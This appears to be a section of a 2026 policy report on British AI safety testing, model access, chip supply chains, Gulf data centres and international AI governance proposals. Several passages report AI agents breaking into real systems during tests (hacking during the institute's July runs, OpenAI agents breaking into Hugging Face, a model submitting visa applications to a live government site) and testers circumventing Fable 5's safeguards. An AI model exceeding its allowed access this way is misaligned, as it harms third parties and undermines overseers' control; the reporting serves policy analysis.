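The best evidence that testing makes models safer comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the institute and its American counterpart. OpenAI said the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said it had restructured a safeguard after testers found a way around it. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but by describing these fixes they also admitted that their own checks had missed problems.

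It is harder to show what the institute achieved with Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's work on breaking safeguards, said that day that he and a colleague had got around the model's protections within hours and made "substantial progress" towards a method that would work on almost any request (The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*). Anthropic said that none of its outside testers had found such a universal method (Quartz, 2026), which is compatible with Davies's account. A week later a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released the model regardless of the institute's findings, and the minister did not dispute it (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

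The American export order that followed on 12 June came after a report from Amazon alarmed the Commerce Department, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by The Stack. The institute therefore cannot take credit or blame for the order.

The effects inside Britain are better documented. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, used what they had learned from Mythos to advise companies and regulators, and published joint guidance on preparing for such models. The minister told the Lords that basic precautions make the models much less effective. Many organisations neglect these precautions. *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK government* reports that ministers also wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses about a new cyber-resilience pledge. However, the growth of ordinary cybercrime would have justified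 that letter anyway.

After the July runs, the clearest changes were to the institute's own methods. It began building limits on where agents can go online and monitoring that can block them during a test. It also planned an outside review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told Axios that the incident underscored the need for a broader conversation about safe testing, but that statement did not commit it to changing Mythos 5 (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

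### Who had access to Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their own systems. The American government and Britain's institute also had access. Anthropic later offered the EU access and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that the rest of the world was excluded.

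The excluded governments could read the institute's published results, which gave them some idea of how urgent the danger was, but they could not use the model to search their own systems for flaws. Fixes to widely used software reach every country through ordinary updates, but none of the organisations with access had much reason to check a program that only Kenyan hospitals or Indonesian tax offices use. If criminals obtained a similar model, those systems would be among the easiest targets.

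Britain's own access changed several times within five months:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's models | Position of Britain's institute |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes to selected organisations | Tests it and publishes results |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, Mythos 5 to vetted organisations | Has tested both before launch |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both worldwide after the US order | Loses access |
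| 30 June | Washington lifts the order | Can test again, and runs Mythos 5 in July |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes to approved partners | Reportedly had no access before release |

The June order took effect within hours, and three years of cooperation on testing did not protect Britain from it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order covered even cyber defenders from America's international partners. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Stack that while the ban lasted, the British testers could not help Anthropic repair the weaknesses that worried Washington. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government lobbied for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", though that answer comes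 from one unnamed source in The Telegraph.

### Access without a right to it

In the September case, Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute, as far as anyone knows. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relies on the Financial Times, says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations did get the model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report, but said the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

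Anthropic has not explained its decision, which came a month after the institute published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5. Nothing shows that the account led to the decision, and OpenAI continued to provide models afterwards. Even so, a tester that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

British testers may also have to wait behind American ones. An executive order that Trump signed in early June asks developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the threshold for which models qualify is classified, so no other country can see it. Britain can still offer developers more continuity than the American testing centre, whose director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his appointment, according to Capacity.

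The peer who complained about Fable 5 wanted a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a dangerous model's launch in Britain, but the minister did not promise one. Such a ban would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against Britain, and it might make developers less open. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute may get more access partly because it cannot penalise companies.

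A narrower law could require early access without requiring approval. A developer that wanted to sell any model in Britain would have to let the institute test its most capable one before release. This would add little burden for most developers, since they already do it. Anthropic would have had to either share Mythos 5.1 with the institute or keep Fable 5.1, which it released on the same day, off the British market. The law would not secure access if the US government ordered a company to refuse.

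### British policy in autumn 2026

The government has moved slowly towards legislation. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The same day, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Days later the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but left room for narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

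According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Narayan announced in October that the government would consider legislation to make reporting serious AI incidents compulsory. This commitment was weaker than the one Australia made a month later. But a duty to report would help address Britain's weakness, because it would give the government information that did not depend on a developer's invitation.

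The effect of a British reporting duty would depend on its threshold, whom it covered and whether it required an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their state's threshold for a compulsory report, and that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A British threshold based on deaths or damage would miss most of 2026's incidents. A duty that applied only to developers would also have missed the July runs, because the institute was operating the agents.

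In October, the White House began designing its own system for laboratories to report incidents to American officials. One reason, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), was that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during tests. If companies report only to Washington, Britain will hear about such events only if the American government or the company chooses to tell it.

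### Sharing the skill with other countries

Few countries could afford to copy the British institute, and developers would not welcome dozens of separate testers. An international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, is meant to spread testing methods instead. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its Mythos test, and that Britain would publish best practice for evaluations at the network's July meeting (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House says the network is loose and not designed for political action, and wants it to share warnings and support rapid-response teams in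 a crisis.

Singapore's institute, which is smaller than Britain's and based at a university, led a joint exercise in 2025 in which participants tested two models in ten languages. They found that safeguards worked less well in some languages than in English. The models were openly available, so the testers did not need the developers' permission. Japan's institute, part of a government technology agency, has concentrated on testing guides that companies can apply themselves. Neither institute has a public record of pre-release tests comparable to Britain's, so both depend largely on others for information about the most dangerous models.

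On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing AI and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations, but this sharing could save Norwegian testers years of trial and error. The statement does not promise them access to any model before release, and Britain could hardly offer it, because developers decide who gets early access.

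Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further at the UN General Assembly in September by committing Britain to lead on a global agreement on AI, although Britain was not among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call. Chatham House thinks Britain can strengthen its position by coordinating other middle powers, and Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to do so. Any agreement with real limits would need people who can check whether a model complies, and the British government has more of them than almost any other. But they work on American models, and an agreement that Washington opposed could end their access.

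## Chips, energy and data centres: Pax Silica and the Gulf states

The American companies that British testers rely on for access to frontier models depend on other countries for their hardware. The most advanced AI chips need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory, and most of them are made in Taiwan. The Gulf states offer electricity, land and money for data centres. Any of these suppliers could in principle slow frontier AI down or attach safety conditions to it, but so far they have mostly traded that leverage for access to American technology. The best-known case of a supplier holding equipment back is the Dutch government's decision, under American pressure, to restrict exports to China.

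### Where the chips come from

Nvidia designs AI processors in California but has no factories. Its main manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, prints the circuits on silicon wafers with ASML's machines. TSMC then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. A shortage of any part delays the finished chip.

| Input | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Time to replace |
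|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | A decade or more |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About nine-tenths | Several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About four-fifths | Two to three years |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips | A handful of Japanese companies | About nine-tenths | One to several years |

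The shares are approximate figures for 2025, and the replacement times are rough estimates for a rich country with skilled engineers.

ASML has the strongest position. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength lets them draw finer circuits than any other machine in mass production. The company spent about 17 years and more than €6 billion developing them, and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, do not make EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

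TSMC's lead is also large, but some of its advanced production is moving to the United States. Its factory in Arizona began making advanced chips in late 2024 and started on Nvidia's processors a year later, though most of the packaging still took place in Taiwan. Each new American factory makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, which relies on American support against China. The American company Micron already makes most of the memory chips that the two Korean companies do not, and could expand given a few years to build.

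A dispute in 2019 suggests that Japanese materials are easier to replace than they seem. Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean factories kept running by using stocks, imports that Japan did license and new sources, including a plant in Belgium for one of the chemicals. The Korean government then paid to develop domestic suppliers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Restricting exports gives customers a reason to develop other sources so that the same restrictions would not work again.

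China has leverage further up the supply chain, in mineral refining. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%.

### The Dutch controls on lithography machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials spent months arguing against the sale, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited Washington in July 2019, they showed his delegation an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just run out, and the Dutch government did not renew it, so ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

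The United States then wanted to restrict an older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with the best DUV machines by exposing each layer several times, although this costs more and spoils more chips. After imposing its own controls in October 2022, the Biden administration reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher announced a licence requirement for the better DUV machines in March, and it took effect in September. The rule did not name China. By the end of the year Washington had unilaterally claimed authority over two older models as well, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those too. The Dutch government made each of these decisions itself, but under American pressure.

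Chinese chipmakers initially responded to the Dutch controls by buying whatever the rules still allowed, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), two Chinese memory companies now have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has also used DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Without EUV machines, it makes fewer processors at a higher cost, and Chinese AI companies remain short of them. The Dutch controls probably caused much of this shortage, but American bans on other chipmaking tools and on Nvidia's best chips contributed, and nobody can separate the effects precisely.

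A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go much further. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, explains that allies would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt comparable restrictions. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment. The bill also covers repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories, which matters more than new sales because the stockpiled machines need regular maintenance. IO+ estimates that without this maintenance, Chinese factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

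The Dutch foreign ministry calls the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that it would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a commercial reason to argue this, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. But China's EUV prototype does show that denying China the machines encourages it to copy them. The objections seem to have failed in Washington. By 4 December, the last committee chair whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If it becomes law, ASML will keep its monopoly, but the US government will largely decide how to use that monopoly against China.

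### Could a supplier use the lever against Washington?

China has shown that pressure on supplies can work against the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which go into magnets, chipmaking tools and weapons. Within weeks the two governments made a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

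The Netherlands is in a much weaker position. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop production by withholding it. *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (IO+, 2026) reports that the machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia. An embargo aimed at American AI companies would therefore have to hit chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea too. It would also work slowly, because a chipmaker needs months to install a machine and several more to produce finished chips. A shortage might not reach American data centres for a year or more. The United States could retaliate within days, and the Netherlands relies on it for defence through NATO.

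Anton Leicht wants middle powers to concentrate on deploying AI. If they tried to build a frontier model of their own, the United States would probably refuse them chips, and he suggests they could respond by threatening to slow deliveries of Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. This threat would be more credible than a Dutch threat alone, because American companies could not work around several suppliers at once. Brookings advises against any such pressure.

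Withholding chipmaking machines is also a poorly targeted way to reduce catastrophic risk, because it would slow every developer that buys TSMC's chips, whether careful or careless. A government that thought all frontier development was moving too fast might want that, but no supplier state has proposed it. A demand that a particular company test its models is much easier to enforce through market access.

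### Capital and electricity in the Gulf

The UAE has money and power stations, and its government can approve a large site quickly. Abu Dhabi's state funds manage more than $1.5 trillion. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover 26 square kilometres and eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, nearly the full capacity of the UAE's four-reactor nuclear plant. G42, a technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, is building the campus.

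The campus includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate. The partners planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. If each processor needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, 200 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 processors and the finished campus about 2.5 million. Leicht guesses that a new frontier project would need about three million.

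Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE. Its state investment fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with plans for nearly two gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and six by 2034. Saudi Arabia has the same advantages as the UAE, plus more land and a larger population, but depends just as heavily on American chips.

Those chips have arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At two kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the power capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. The UAE also promised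 to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

A year later BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule against Chinese firms' remote use of American chips that also affects the Gulf. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, unless the transaction involves only preapproved organisations (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia. Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November when he spoke against American data centres abroad.

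### Who controls the machines in a dispute

If the UAE and the United States fell out after the campus opened, the UAE could cut the power or send police into the building. Nvidia says its chips contain no remote off switch, so seized processors would keep working, and G42 could use them to run models that anyone can download. But OpenAI could delete its own models from the site, and G42 would get no more American chips, spare parts or support. Processors fall well behind the newest ones within a few years, so the benefit of seizing them would shrink quickly.

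American law also applies to chips after they are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of chips already installed abroad may need new American permission if a change in their use gives a Chinese company, or one from another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000 on this measure, so the limit is about 760 such chips, a tiny part of a large data centre. American officials cannot easily see what a foreign data centre is running, but another bill being added to the defence package, the Chip Security Act, is meant to help them track where exported chips go.

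The UAE therefore has more control over the machines already on its soil, while the United States controls the supply of new ones. That should make both sides careful, but hosting the machines in the UAE also creates security risks. A frontier model that runs in Abu Dhabi has to be stored there, at least in encrypted form, and a thief might copy it. American officials already worry about the Gulf's links with China, and Carnegie India quotes the concern that allies such as the UAE increasingly "engage with China in developing their AI capacity". The site could also become a military target. Houthi forces in Yemen hit Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022.

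### Pax Silica, from Washington to San Francisco

According to ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026), seven countries signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The UAE and the Netherlands attended but did not sign. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the signatories agreed to secure supplies for the AI industry, cooperate on chips, data infrastructure and mineral refining, and reduce "coercive dependencies". They also want to protect private investment from dumping and overproduction, a complaint about China, which the text does not name. The State Department said the group was "not about isolating others" (The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*).

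Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026. India joined in February and stayed in BRICS. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece followed in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), after France had at first opposed the EU's membership. By November the group had 26 members.

Fewer countries signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. They agreed that they should together protect "sensitive technologies" and the critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power systems and communications networks. Sensitive technologies are goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence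 or economic advantage. The declaration proposes five working groups but sets no deadlines or penalties. The UAE's state news agency adds that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)).

An American official told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, according to Anews. As far as is known, they had not signed by early December, and The Standard still reported ten partners on 22 November. The Dutch had a reason to hesitate, since they were fighting the MATCH Act at the time, but no government has explained the delay.

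Neither declaration covers AI safety in the sense of how a model behaves, or asks companies to test models, report accidents or keep dangerous abilities out of public hands. The San Francisco text comes closest by mentioning the "unauthorized transfer or misuse" of sensitive technologies and proposing a working group on security and resilience. Protection against theft reduces catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while under its owner's control.

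In June, 35 countries signed a related American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Governments that want to discuss safety have done so elsewhere. Five days before the San Francisco meeting, the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

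Membership might also limit whom a country can work with. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, which Reuters obtained in August. The draft warned that nobody could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among allies. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter, and members have not acted as if bound by it. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety, and Singapore promoted cooperation with Chinese partners in healthcare and manufacturing.

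### Trading computing power for access

Leicht thinks most middle powers should integrate more closely with the American supply chain. He advises them to build data centres quickly and rent the capacity to American AI companies. In return, the companies would promise to sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. He wants governments to make these deals with companies because an agreement with Washington could collapse in a dispute over trade or defence. A company with billions of dollars invested abroad would have its own reason to lobby for its hosts.

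The American order of June 2026 shows the limits of this plan. No contract could have allowed Anthropic to keep serving foreign customers while the order was in force. Suppose a developer has 5% of its computing power in a host country. If it obeys an American order and breaks its promise to the host, the host can take away that 5%. If it disobeys, the United States can interfere with the other 95%, fine the company and prosecute its managers. The developer will therefore obey and then lobby for the host to be exempted, which improves the host's chance of an exemption but doesn't guarantee access.

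The UAE comes closest to testing Leicht's idea. Its bargain has brought it licences, a major OpenAI project and membership of Pax Silica. It is still subject to the licence rule of November 2026, though the exception for preapproved organisations may prove generous. Few other countries could offer as much. A state without spare electricity or a sovereign fund would have to borrow heavily to build data centres whose value depends on American permission.

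### Pooling and hedging

Brookings would rather see Europe, Japan and South Korea share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would begin with AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where American companies are less dominant and buyers care who controls the system. Public agencies could be the first customers, since EU authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. The countries could also stockpile processors and keep downloadable models ready in case a supplier cut them off.

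Brookings admits that the plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. Europe's record with joint projects is mixed. Airbus succeeded because one company was responsible for delivering aircraft and had firm orders for them. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American providers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining position.

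In early December 2026, eight European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, announced joint projects in Paris. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that ASML and Mistral will develop computing capacity for advanced models. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion. That is roughly half of one per cent of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. Leicht estimates that a full effort to develop frontier AI would cost about $500 billion over four years, and he doubts that any treasury would pay for it.

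Hedging, one of the routes Chatham House recommends, is cheaper. A government uses American, Chinese and domestic systems side by side, so that no single supplier can stop its hospitals or tax office from working. Singapore already tries to work with both American and Chinese systems. A downloaded Chinese model, like those some Russian companies build on, is a good reserve, though it may be less capable than the model it replaces, and anyone can remove its safeguards. A country that spreads its purchases among several suppliers also has less influence over each of them.

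These strategies would affect catastrophic risk differently. Pooling could pay for testers no single country could afford, but it would also add a competitor to the race if it produced another frontier developer. Hedging protects a country against a supplier's decisions but does little about dangerous models. A compute-for-access deal could include stronger safety conditions than its supporters usually propose. The host could require its tenant to report incidents within days, protect stored models against theft and let the host cut the power to an agent that had escaped control. Meeting these conditions would cost a developer much less than moving a data centre, so a host could reasonably insist on them before construction began. The published terms of the Abu Dhabi project include security rules to prevent unauthorised access to the chips, but no such conditions on how the models behave.

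## The Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier models

In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a call for mandatory testing of the most capable models, in New York during the UN General Assembly. Other leaders joined them, including those of Australia and Kenya. The foreign minister of the UAE also endorsed the call, although the UAE has not publicly set conditions on model behaviour for the data centres it hosts for American companies. The call has no legal force. In November, a meeting in Paris produced a related declaration, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but it had far fewer government signatories than the call had government endorsements.

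### What the signatories want

The statement published by the President of Finland is less than a page long and contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

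The first request is addressed to the wrong party, because only a law or a treaty could make a test mandatory for companies, and none of the signatories promised one in the text. The signatories were alarmed partly by AI systems that broke into real systems during tests, and requiring tests before deployment does little to prevent such accidents. Shared incident reports would help more, provided companies had to report what happens in their laboratories.

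Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway told the newspaper VG that the initiative responded to concerns from people in AI companies, according to Anews. Norwegian AI researchers disagreed about the specific risks and the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for one days earlier. The signatories welcomed other recent initiatives without naming them. Microsoft had just released a draft code of conduct for frontier developers, and Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation.

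### Who signed

The first list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the UAE. Hindustan Times notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

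Later totals vary. The Indian Express counted 28 countries at the start of October, and by the end of the month Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr wrote of more than 30 political leaders. Both figures may refer to nearly the same list, since several leaders can come from one country. It is unclear whether France has since joined.

Together, these governments have more influence than their size suggests. The Netherlands licenses the export of ASML's machines, the UAE hosts data centres, and the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act. Five of the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes are on the first list. But the American and British governments, which have the most experience testing unreleased frontier models, are not on it. Neither are Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, whose markets would matter if the group wanted to pressure developers.

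### What an international institution would need

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest kind to check. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. With cooling, they use about 40 megawatts, so a government could find them through power contracts and chip sales. To reach 10²⁴ operations in the same time, the developer needs only about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary office building could supply.

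Better algorithms make such a threshold less useful every year. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which about 1,100 of the same chips could perform in 100 days. The institution would have to keep lowering its threshold and watch many more sites as a result.

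The signatories chose capability thresholds, which are closer to the danger but harder to measure. If the threshold were a 50% success rate, for example, Mythos Preview's ten attempts at the British network simulation would be too few to show whether the model had crossed it. Measuring the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts. The result also depends on how much computing power and which tools the testers give the model, so the institution would have to specify both.

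It would then need access. Someone would have to tell it that a model has reached the threshold, and at first only the developer knows. A company may use a model internally for months before offering it to customers, so testing would have to begin during or soon after training. Evaluators would need logs of what the developer's own agents have done and, like Britain's institute, access to the model without its filters. The signatories ask for "sufficient access" but don't define it.

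*Inspectors* would be scarce because developers compete for the same people, and neither the United States nor China would want the other's citizens examining its best models. The institution could avoid some of these problems by letting national institutes run agreed tests and then checking their methods and results. That would be cheaper, but other countries would have to trust an American institute's report on an American model.

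The signatories say least about who would have the authority to stop a model. If a laboratory in California crossed a threshold, the assembled governments could ask the United States to order a pause, but the United States could refuse. They would then need leverage, such as the ability to withhold access to their markets. Hindustan Times observes that the statement does not specify thresholds or set up an agency or a testing regime, and leaves these to negotiation.

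### How far the comparison with the nuclear agency holds

Støre compared the proposed body with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. The comparison is strongest for hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its case for a similar agency on frontier developers' need for "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and a steady supply of advanced chips. Inspectors could count chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The paper explicitly assumes that more computing power will continue to drive most progress, and its case is weaker if better algorithms become the main driver.

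The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and tries to detect the diversion of that amount within a month if the material is ready for use. No comparable figure exists for AI. Plutonium is also hard to make and impossible to copy, whereas a thief could carry a trillion-parameter AI model on a single portable drive. An AI agency could therefore monitor training far more easily than it could trace a model afterwards.

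The larger difference is who accepts inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must open their nuclear sites to inspectors. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to, although they have voluntarily offered some civilian sites, and the IAEA doesn't inspect their arsenals. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect Norway and Kenya but not the American and Chinese laboratories it was meant to oversee.

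The IAEA has also depended on the superpowers from the start. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, it opened in 1957 after Washington and Moscow had agreed on its statute, and the treaty that made broad inspections compulsory for most states took effect only in 1970. Even then, inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. They did better in North Korea, where they found in 1992 that the plutonium samples did not match the government's declarations. The agency reported this to the Security Council, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

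The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better model in that its inspectors visit private chemical plants in member states including the United States, China and Russia, under rules that let companies protect their trade secrets. American chemical companies supported the treaty that created it. Frontier developers might accept similar inspections if their competitors had to accept them too. But the two superpowers had already decided they could do without chemical weapons, and neither has decided that about more capable AI.

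### What the UN already has

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on AI's risks, benefits and effects. They summarise research without telling governments what to do, and they do not cover military AI. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

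The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary, but the meeting makes no binding decisions.

On the day Norway and Finland launched their call, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" and needed to change, The Straits Times reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and urged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to share their expertise with the panel. He had to ask because the panel has no right to see an unreleased model or a company's incident records. The UN already has a body that can assess evidence and a place for states to discuss it, but the verification that Norway and Finland want would be new.

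### The Paris declaration

Emmanuel Macron had been working towards an agreement since the G7 summit in Évian in June, which took place days after the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the leaders there that an international forum should set "globally accepted standards for testing". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, summed up the discussion as a consensus that "we need something".

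On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the US Treasury secretary and heads of state or government from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration.

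The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, based partly on the work of the network of safety institutes. Evaluators should look especially at loss of control and at misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format. The signatories also want earlier warnings and better reports of serious incidents, and will study a separate mechanism for international cooperation on such incidents.

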